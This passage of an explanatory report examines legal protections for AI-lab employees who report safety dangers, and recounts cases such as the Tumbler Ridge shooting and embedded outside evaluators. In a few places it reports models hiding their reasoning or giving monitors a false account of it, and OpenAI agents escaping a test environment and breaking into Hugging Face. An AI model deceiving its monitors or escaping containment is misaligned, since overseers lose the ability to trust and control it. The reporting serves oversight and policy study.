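Suppose first that the company's published framework bars general staff from using a model that crosses the biological weapons threshold until a particular safeguard is in place. The evaluator's model crossed the threshold, the safeguard is missing and engineers are using the model. The company has broken SB 53. It doesn't have to report its own breach, but any employee may do so without showing that the danger is catastrophic. The law protects anyone the company employs, whatever their job, who has reasonable cause to believe it broke the framework. The company can rewrite the framework to avoid future breaches, but that doesn't undo this one. Employees may have to wait up to 30 days to see the new version.

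A danger below the catastrophic-risk threshold is much harder to report. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.

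Suppose the evaluator finds that a second model could help someone make a poison that would kill about 30 people. If this breaks no law and no promise in the framework, SB 53 doesn't protect her if she reports it. LawAI makes the same point with a risk of 49 deaths. It also notes that harm spread over separate incidents may not count, so a model that could help ten poisoners kill 20 people each might still fall below the threshold.

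The Act sets a threshold for the size of the disaster but not for its probability. A 10% chance of 10,000 deaths could easily be a foreseeable and material risk, while the near-certain death of 30 people couldn't meet the definition. Uncertainty may even help an employee. If her best estimate is 30 deaths but the evidence gives a real chance of 100, she can argue that a risk of more than 50 is foreseeable. LawAI worries, reasonably, that few employees will want to risk their careers on this kind of calculation.

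Contractors have the weakest position. SB 53 wouldn't protect an evaluator at an outside testing firm, because the California Labor Code generally covers only employees. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company for a long period might persuade a court to treat her as its employee, but a testing firm's staff would find that difficult. If a critical safety incident had already happened, the evaluator could report it to the Office of Emergency Services, as any member of the public may, but the developer could still end her contract.

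The contractor's best protected route may be through a covered employee of the developer. She can give her finding to the developer, which is her job anyway, and make sure it reaches such an employee, who can take it to the Attorney General with full protection. This works only if the employee is willing to take the risk that the contractor couldn't. The developer's risk summary should also include the finding if it forms part of an assessment of internal use.

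SB 53 also has limits for employees on government projects. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and the Act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. An evaluator who tests a model for a defence agency should therefore check the contract before relying on California law.

### New York, Illinois and California's auditor registry

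DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) groups the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois together as laws that impose obligations on developers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a framework and report critical safety incidents, but it gives them 72 hours to report instead of SB 53's 15 days. The shorter deadline doesn't make developers report dangers that have not yet become incidents, and the Act doesn't require employees to report anything.

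The RAISE Act leaves employee protection to New York's general whistleblower law, which is better than SB 53 in some ways. As LawAI notes, it protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and a risk to one person can be enough. An employee could therefore report the danger of 30 deaths. The law also covers self-employed contractors, so a freelance tester could report what she found. Before going to a public body, both would normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer, unless, for example, the danger is imminent and serious. The evaluator has already made that effort. The law doesn't protect disclosure to the press.

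Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028. An outside auditor who checks whether a developer follows its framework should find some breaches that employees are afraid to report. But auditors normally report to the client that hired them, so an audit requirement alone doesn't ensure that the government learns of their findings. This is why accountants needed a separate duty under Section 10A to go to the SEC. AI auditors need a similar duty, because otherwise a finding that a safeguard is missing may reach only the people who left it out.

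California's AB 1405 provides for a public registry in which AI auditors enrol and a way for people to report an auditor's misconduct. This could help with the problem of lenient auditors, because a state that knows who the auditors are can keep track of complaints about them. But enrolling doesn't oblige an auditor to tell the state that a client's model is dangerous.

### Serious incidents under the AI Act

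The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. One death can be a serious incident, as can serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, so the threshold for harm is much lower than California's for catastrophic risk.

The EU's code of practice adds deadlines for signatories to report incidents to the AI Office. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health. SB 53, by contrast, might never require a company to tell California that its model was stolen.

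The duty still concerns incidents, so the evaluator's test result wouldn't trigger it. Signatories also send the AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time they put the model on the European market, and that report should include results like hers. This is useful when the company is about to release a model, but the company may never file such a report for a model it never releases. The incident duty applies to the developer. Employees and outside testers have no duty to report what the developer doesn't, although the Whistleblower Directive may protect those who do.

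### The federal whistleblower bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect employees and contractors throughout the United States who disclose an "AI violation" or security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. An "AI violation" is a breach of federal law related to AI or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

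Under this second meaning of an AI violation, which covers unheeded concerns, the evaluator would need a reasonable belief that the danger was substantial and specific and that the company had failed to respond appropriately. She wouldn't have to find a false statement to investors, a broken promise or 51 potential victims; a danger to 30 people could qualify. The company's breaking of its framework could count as a sign of an inadequate response, though it isn't in itself a breach of federal law.

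She could report to a regulator, the Attorney General, a law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, or someone at the company with authority over her or the problem. The press isn't a permitted recipient. If the company retaliated, she could get her job back with double back pay and damages. She would take her case to the Labor Department first, and could go to federal court if the department made no final decision within 180 days. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration before she used them.

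The bill doesn't define an appropriate response or set a time limit for one. If the head of department rejects her concern and gives reasons, he has responded, and a court would have to decide whether she could reasonably believe the response was inappropriate. Read strictly, the bill also doesn't cover her first report of a danger to a manager, because the company hasn't yet had a chance to respond. Courts might well read the bill more generously, but Congress could avoid the problem by protecting reports of the danger itself.

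The bill may also protect contractors less than it appears to. It restricts employers, which it defines as those who pay the individual for her work. This clearly covers a freelance tester whom the developer pays directly. If the developer pays a testing firm and the firm pays its staff, the firm couldn't punish a tester for speaking up, but the developer might still be free to stop using the firm.

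Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Congress should expand the current proposals, and that good whistleblower law has to suit the industry it covers.

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. The U.S. Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single senator can block by objecting. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, a member will have to introduce it again.

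### The FRONTIER Act

The second federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would change what companies have to report. It began as part of a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. The draft had a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protections. The sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*) and introduced the safety rules separately as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July.

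The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act lists no section on whistleblowers. That may be because of the other bill, which Obernolte also supports. But if Congress passed only the FRONTIER Act, a company's duties would be much stronger than the protection for anyone who reported violations.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require much more of developers than SB 53 does. A large developer would have to report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, as well as incidents. Stolen weights or loss of control would count as an incident even if no one was killed or injured, so a developer would have to report a theft even if the thief hadn't yet done anything with the model. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

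The largest developers, those that over the previous three years had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development, would also need an independent verification organisation. This licensed outside body could see unredacted records at any time. If the verifier determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

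This provision resembles Section 10A more closely than anything else in these laws and bills. The verifier would have to make the referral within 72 hours of reaching its conclusion. Unlike an accountant, it wouldn't first have to find that management and the board had failed to fix the problem. A referral could also lead to action much faster than a letter to the SEC usually does. A provisional order could take effect on a preliminary finding and last 45 days, and a final order could last 90. The Secretary would have to justify the order in an expedited hearing, which gives the company some protection against a mistaken alarm.

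The bill also tries to stop verifiers from being too lenient. The government would license them, check their independence from the AI industry, and revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards. A verifier could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended a proper fix that the developer then ignored. It would therefore have a strong reason, which most employees lack, to put problems in writing.

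But the 72 hours begin only after the verifier decides that the risk is imminent. The audit cases suggest that failures will occur at this step, since accountants mostly failed by not investigating warning signs. The bill defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending", so people could disagree about whether a dangerous model that nobody has misused qualifies. The duty to refer also belongs to the organisation, so a junior employee whose managers rejected her concern would be in the same position as the evaluator.

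### What would happen to state law

A federal law can preempt, or override, state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described the preemption provision in the June draft. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the clause's targets, so "new" may not spare laws already in force.

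Employee protection isn't one of the three subjects, and the bill preserves generally applicable laws, so California's general whistleblower statute would probably survive. That statute also covers violations of federal law, so an employee could use it to report that her company had broken the FRONTIER Act. SB 53's own protections are less certain. A covered employee's right to report a breach of California's transparency rules would mean little if those rules no longer applied. Her right to report a catastrophic danger doesn't depend on those rules, but a developer might argue that it is part of the same state scheme. Losing that right would hurt her most when no law has been broken, because the general statute wouldn't protect her then.

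On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a new version of the bill with "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that she hadn't released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

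If the federal bill set only minimum standards, its broader definition of an incident would probably replace the narrow one in SB 53. SB 53's employee protections could remain, since the federal bill as introduced contains no equivalent. But someone would have to decide which law is more protective, and a court might not do so until after an employee had acted on their own reading of the two laws.

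Like the whistleblower bill, the FRONTIER Act will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes it first. Democrats will control both chambers from that date, so Trahan's version has better prospects than the original. The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws through an executive order and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that neither is a statute. For now, an employee in California can still rely on SB 53.

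## What has happened to safety concerns raised inside AI developers?

SB 53 requires large developers to run an internal channel for safety concerns but leaves most of the channel's design to them. OpenAI has published detailed rules for its own channel. Its competitors have published much less, and none of them seems to report how many concerns staff raise or how many lead to a change. Most of what outsiders know about particular cases therefore comes from lawsuits, former employees and anonymous sources, and the companies dispute some of it.

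### OpenAI's two procedures

In its Raising Concerns Policy of 12 January, OpenAI (2026) separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns". Misconduct includes fraud, harassment and intentional breaches of the company's AI policies. An AI safety concern is a good-faith concern that a model or product could harm customers, other people or society. Staff can report either kind to a manager, the Compliance department or that department's Integrity Line, a hotline that accepts anonymous reports.

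OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest, assigns an investigator and normally updates the person who made the report within 30 days. It also tells them when it has resolved the matter, with as much detail as privacy and the law allow.

When OpenAI's Compliance team receives a report about AI safety, it consults specialists and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If they are, it can close the review. Otherwise it can take the matter to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation. Compliance tells the person who made the report when the review has ended, but the policy sets no deadline and doesn't promise to give reasons.

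OpenAI's policy gives employees no way to appeal an outcome they disagree with. OpenAI asks them to consider whether the decision came from good intentions, sound reasoning and meaningful debate, and warns that not every concern will be resolved to the employee's complete satisfaction.

Suppose the AI evaluator worked at OpenAI and sent her result to the Integrity Line. If her department head had never seen it, Compliance would probably find out and pass it to someone who could act. The procedure would also help if somebody had cut the result from a summary, because Compliance asks what the decision-makers knew. It would help much less if the department head had read the result and rejected it. Compliance could then conclude that the right person had made an informed decision, without anyone else judging whether the model was dangerous. There is a case for this, since compliance officers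 can't assess a biological weapons test. The Safety Advisory Group might be able to, but the policy lets Compliance and the specialists decide whether to ask it.

She might do better to report the problem as misconduct. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its safety framework as an AI safety concern, but counts an *intentional* violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct. A missing safeguard could therefore go through either procedure, depending on whether someone left it out on purpose. She may not know whether the omission was deliberate, so she should mention both possibilities in her report.

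OpenAI also tells staff that they may report to an outside authority without informing the company first, and gives the California Attorney General's hotline as an example. Unauthorised leaks to the media count as misconduct. OpenAI (2026) said when it announced the policy that trade secrets remain confidential because its technology affects US national security, with an exception for legally protected disclosures.

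OpenAI's promise not to retaliate covers contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company, so on paper it protects more people than SB 53 does. But AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, points out that internal policies create enforceable rights only if they explicitly say so and no employment contract takes those rights away. A contractor who lost her work after raising a concern might therefore have no claim in court, even though the policy covers her.

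An earlier version of the policy (OpenAI, 2024) prohibited staff from trying to identify anonymous users of the Integrity Line. In the 2026 version, OpenAI says it can't access the metadata that would identify them. This prevents a technical search, but a manager may still guess who wrote a report if only three people saw the test result it describes.

### What other developers have published

In July 2025, AIWI began asking developers to publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI said that only OpenAI had already done so. OpenAI had published its policy only after a public dispute over its exit agreements. AIWI's proposed minimum standard includes time limits for feedback and a way to appeal, but OpenAI's policy has neither for safety concerns.

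The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers about their policies that same month. xAI said it had a non-public policy that covered only its own employees. When the institute asked again in November, Anthropic said it expected to publish more soon, and Google pointed to its public code of conduct and several internal policies.

Anthropic had already published part of its procedure in its safety framework. Under the October 2024 version, which it has since revised, staff could anonymously tell the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the framework, that the company might have broken it. Anthropic promised to investigate these reports and to provide a way to take complaints about that officer to the board. It also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses, which forbid people to criticise a company, to stop staff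 from raising safety concerns in public. But in the framework Anthropic didn't promise an answer or an appeal to people who reported concerns. The channel was for reporting breaches of the framework, so it was little use to an employee who thought the framework was too weak.

Google's code of conduct directs staff with concerns to a manager, human resources or an ethics helpline, and forbids retaliation. Meta's code is similar. Both are general codes for large workforces, so they don't specify who decides whether an AI model is too dangerous or how an engineer can challenge that decision.

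A policy is also of little use to staff who don't know about it. Many of the current and former employees interviewed for AIWI's campaign didn't know, understand or trust their company's reporting system, and one felt uncomfortable asking how it worked. The interviewees were people willing to talk to a whistleblowing group, and the sample size wasn't published, so the interviews can't show how common the problem is.

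AIWI also cites research finding that people who reported internally account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure alone doesn't show that reporting internally is riskier than going outside first. If 90 of every 100 whistleblowers report internally, they would make up 90% of the cases even if everyone faced the same risk.

### Tumbler Ridge: the decision in June 2025

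In the best-documented case, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in June 2025. Over several days, she had described scenarios involving gun violence, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought her messages pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to tell the Canadian police.

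OpenAI banned the account but didn't contact the police. It said it referred users to law enforcement only if there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" from what it could see at the time. She added that OpenAI has to protect the privacy of the vast majority of users, who use its tools responsibly.

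No public report suggests that any of the employees went to the police themselves. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five pupils and an education assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. About two dozen other people were injured. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) once it learned of the attack. The debate among its staff became public ten days later.

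The leaders' rejection was reasoned, because they had a rule and their reason for not acting addressed the employees' claim, which a release date would not have done. But the rule may have been too strict. O'Leary wrote in her letter that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may not mention the target, the means and the timing in a chat, and that it would refer the same account under the new criteria.

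She dated the work on the new criteria to "several months ago". Global News asked OpenAI exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. If they took effect before the shooting, OpenAI could have rechecked recent borderline cases it had rejected under the old, higher threshold, and might have found this account.

The employees' warning turned out to be right, but that alone doesn't prove the threshold was wrong. Judging the threshold also requires knowing how many other accounts worried the reviewers as much and how many of those users hurt anyone.

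An employee who had called the RCMP on her own would have had little legal protection. SB 53 wasn't yet in force, and it would hardly have helped, because an attack on this scale falls below its threshold for a catastrophic risk and the Canadian police are not among the recipients it lists. OpenAI's current policy names law enforcement agencies among the outside authorities that staff may approach. But its examples concern faults in the company's conduct or models, and it doesn't mention employees who want to report a customer.

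### Tumbler Ridge: what the lawsuits allege

Seven families sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026. That month Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW.

OpenAI agrees that it flagged the account, considered a referral and decided against it. The main factual disputes are over what the reviewers recommended and who overruled them. In early press coverage, Fortune (2026) says the dozen employees decided among themselves not to alert the authorities, while The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* attributes the decision to management.

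On 2 September, people who had been at the school filed 30 more complaints. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that they allege OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended alerting the RCMP, and that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, then overruled them. One complaint says that Chris Lehane, the head of that team, or someone under him made the decision, and that Altman ratified it. The plaintiffs make this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but can't yet prove.

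Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him, not to Lehane, and denied that public relations or politics played any role. The plaintiffs have not sued Lehane.

British Columbia and the local school district filed their own suit on 21 September. They want the cost of a new school, among other things, and claim that one phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack (Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The complaint makes a similar allegation about the reviewers, but it draws on whistleblowers' accounts in the Wall Street Journal, according to TVN24's *OpenAI i Sam Altman pozwani po strzelaninie w Kanadzie*. Repeating the allegation in another lawsuit therefore doesn't make it more certain.

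The province also disputes the privacy argument. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* explains that OpenAI's privacy policy for users outside the United States and the EU allowed the company to give personal data to authorities to protect the public. The policy did not require this, so OpenAI had permission to call the police but, if its lawyers are right, no duty to.

The court now has to decide whether OpenAI and Altman had a duty to warn the police. On 18 November, they asked a federal judge to dismiss all 41 lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, arguing that they had no such duty and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). Mark Stacey, who lost his wife in the shooting, relies on a California rule that psychotherapists must protect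 people whom their patients threaten, and argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

Stacey faces another difficulty because California's statute on therapists concerns threats against reasonably identifiable victims. OpenAI's lawyers say that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). Outsiders can't check this because the chat records are sealed. OpenAI wants them to stay sealed, saying that publishing them could harm the RCMP's investigation. The province counts more than 29,000 messages in the records and proposes to black out only the sensitive parts. On 17 December the judge is due to consider a request to unseal records and OpenAI's earlier request to move the litigation to British Columbia.

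OpenAI is resisting disclosure in Canada too. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the company has asked a court to review an order to give documents to British Columbia's privacy commissioner.

Nobody can say whether a referral would have saved the victims. The police had dealt with Van Rootselaar before over her mental health, so they could have read the chats alongside information that OpenAI's reviewers didn't have. This supports referring uncertain cases, though the police might still have found no grounds to act.

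### Reports of a specific fault

In other cases, staff reported a fault in a product or a missing safeguard. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* describes the case of Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer who found that the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, produced violent and sexualised pictures. He told Microsoft, which kept the product on the market. Jones then took his concern to the Federal Trade Commission and the US Senate. Microsoft later updated some of the tool's safety features, and Jones still works at the company.

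According to AIWI, xAI's safety team raised concerns about exposure to child sexual abuse material, and nobody acted on them. In September 2025, more than 30 current and former workers who labelled data for xAI said that its chatbot, Grok, had produced such material when users asked for it.

OpenAI staff told journalists in April 2025 that the company had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days. They said testers of an earlier model had found some dangerous capabilities only two months into a six-month testing period, so a test lasting a few days could have missed them. They also said OpenAI had tested earlier versions of its models and not the versions it released. These claims are specific enough for a regulator to check against test records.

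The two OpenAI employees who questioned the monitoring of tests belong in this group too, because they reported an identifiable weakness in a safeguard.

Outsiders sometimes can't establish whether a company dismissed someone for raising a concern. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice-president who led its product policy team. The Wall Street Journal reported that she had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. She had also told colleagues that the company's protections against child exploitation content weren't effective enough and that it couldn't reliably keep adult material away from teenagers. OpenAI's stated ground for the dismissal was that she had discriminated against a male colleague, and it said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the allegation of discrimination "absolutely false".

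The order of events is consistent with both accounts, because a company can use a complaint as a pretext for removing a critic, and a critic can also be guilty of misconduct. It would help to know when each complaint was made, which of the people who decided to dismiss her knew about her objections at the time, and how the company had treated similar complaints against other managers.

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher at Google, co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Her manager approved the paper, but executives blocked its publication. Gebru set conditions for staying. Google said it was accepting her resignation, while she says it fired her.

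### Disagreement with a company's direction

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it tried to build AI more capable than people. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, putting at risk a stake that AIWI puts at about $2 million, or 85% of his family's wealth. AIWI also cites an estimate from a forum post that more than 500 former employees were bound by such agreements.

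After the terms became public in May 2024, Altman said he was embarrassed by them. OpenAI announced that it would not cancel anyone's vested shares and would release former employees from the agreements. In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's confidentiality terms. Senator Grassley, who later introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, cited the complaint in a letter to the company.

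Kokotajlo also helped to organise *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024. Eleven of its thirteen signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and six of those stayed anonymous. The signatories asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks and not to withhold earned pay from critics. OpenAI responded by pointing to its anonymous hotline and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). AIWI credits Kokotajlo's case with influencing SB 53, though it acknowledges that the direct link is unknown.

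At about the same time, he made a much narrower claim to the New York Times, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without waiting for approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft denied this, then checked and confirmed it. A similar check could not have settled whether OpenAI would behave responsibly in the future.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. Giving up shares makes it harder to dismiss a warning as self-interested, but it isn't evidence that the warning is correct. A warning that broad also gives a regulator nothing specific to investigate unless it includes details such as a test result or a missing safeguard.

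The employees who spoke to Mills in November 2026 raised both kinds of concern. They thought companies should stop training new models, which is a view about strategy. They also described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that hid their reasoning or gave monitors a false account of it. Some felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

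If accurate, those claims about the models matter a great deal for safety. But the article doesn't identify the models, the tests or the dates, so an outsider can't compare the claims with a company's published framework. Because of SB 53's exception for tests designed to elicit deception, a developer might not have to report some of what these employees described.

Managers may not have ignored the employees' concerns. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Employees could reasonably think these steps too small, but they would be disagreeing with a decision rather than getting no response.

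Democratic congressman Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Anyone who accepts such an invitation has good reason to get legal advice first, since SB 53 may not protect a report to a member of Congress.

### Why more staff speak anonymously

AIWI's collection contains 22 cases. The six named whistleblowers spoke out between 2018 and 2024, and most had raised their concerns internally first. The other 16 cases date from March 2025 to February 2026, and in all of them people spoke anonymously through journalists. OpenAI accounts for six of the 16 and xAI for five.

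The collection shows that such cases happen, but it can't show how often internal reporting fails. AIWI started from more than 70 cases that had become public, and it didn't ask the companies for their side. An engineer whose manager fixes the fault has no reason to go to the press, so her case never enters the collection. AIWI found that every named case had some effect on the company, but this is weak evidence of an unknown employee's chances of changing anything, because reports that achieved nothing and attracted no attention are also hard to find.

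Anonymity has its own drawbacks. A journalist may be able to verify who a source is, but readers can't judge how close she was to the events or whether she has a grievance. The company can't easily reply to a claim that lacks dates or names. The source may also not stay anonymous. AIWI describes a report that OpenAI's security team built a special version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, email and documents, and used it to find out which employees had seen information that later appeared in the press.

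A company has a legitimate interest in tracing harmful leaks, but employees can't be sure it will use a leak-tracing tool only for that. An evaluator who discusses her concern in the company's chat system before going further, as any careful employee would, leaves a record that makes her easier to identify.

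## To whom should an AI developer's employee disclose, and how much?

Once the evaluator decides to take her concern further, she has to choose whom to tell. Some recipients could quickly stop the engineers from using the model but may not want to, while others would readily understand her test but have no power over the company. She also has to decide how much to say, because the details that would convince a specialist might also help someone make a weapon.

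The table compares the main recipients as of early December 2026. The protection column assumes she is an employee, because contractors often have less protection.

| Recipient | Power to act | Ability to understand the finding | Confidentiality | Legal protection for her | Risk of spreading dangerous detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board or its safety committee | Can restrict the model at once | Good, if specialists brief it | Stays in the company, but colleagues may guess who reported | Yes, within each law's limits | Low |
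| Embedded outside evaluators | None of their own | High | The company may have to know | No specific protection in California | Low |
| California Attorney General | Can investigate and sue | Limited | Exempt from public records law, but other agencies may see it | Yes | Low |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Collects reports; can't clearly order changes | Limited | No general guarantee | Only for breaches of law | Low |
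| EU AI Office | Can demand documents, restrict models on the EU market and seek fines | Good | Anonymous inbox | If EU law governs her job | Low |
| SEC | Can penalise companies that mislead investors | Good on finance, limited on models | Accepts anonymous reports | For securities matters | Low |
| US and UK testing institutes | Can test and advise | High | No dedicated channel for insiders | Uncertain | Low |
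| Police | Can investigate crimes and stop attackers | Varies | Varies | Mainly for reports of crimes | Low |
| Legislators | Can ask questions; committees can compel answers | Varies | No guarantee | Depends on the law she relies on | Medium |
| Journalists | Publicity only | Varies | May hide her name but publish the facts | None under SB 53; conditional in the EU and Britain | High |
| The public | Pressure only | Varies | None for the facts | As for journalists | Highest |

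### The board and embedded evaluators

The directors can act faster than any outsider. They can restrict access to the model the same day, and they can read the full test without revealing its contents outside the company. But they usually depend on executives for technical advice, and they may have approved the decision the employee objects to.

At Anthropic, a separate trust elects most of the directors. The trustees don't manage staff, so an employee's letter to them may fall outside SB 53, which protects reports to a person with authority over the employee. Writing to the directors would be safer.

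An embedded evaluator works inside the developer on behalf of an outside organisation and can see internal information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it lets outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

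Reuters reports in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

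An insider can save outside investigators a lot of time. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the outside researchers who investigated had only six days on site and left much of the analysis to AI agents with poor judgment. An employee who could point them to the right test record would have been very useful.

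OpenAI's embedded assessment programme makes it difficult for an employee to talk to an outside assessor. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside the company. When an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

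Apollo also has difficulty publishing what it hears from staff. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms that let Apollo publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

Transluce has a more promising route for reporting a finding about an unreleased model. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. But it will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can raise concerns with the committee directly.

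The evaluator's finding may still be outside these organisations' remit. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception, and Apollo is studying whether models undermine their developers' controls. As thezvi points out, none of the four is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. At Anthropic, an organisation called SecureBio does review chemical and biological risks but needs the company's approval to publish.

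An employee also needs to know what she may tell an evaluator. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said they had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he says OpenAI told him orally, without details, that it fired him because of how he communicated with METR. He adds that talking to METR was his job. Balesni denies leaking intellectual property.

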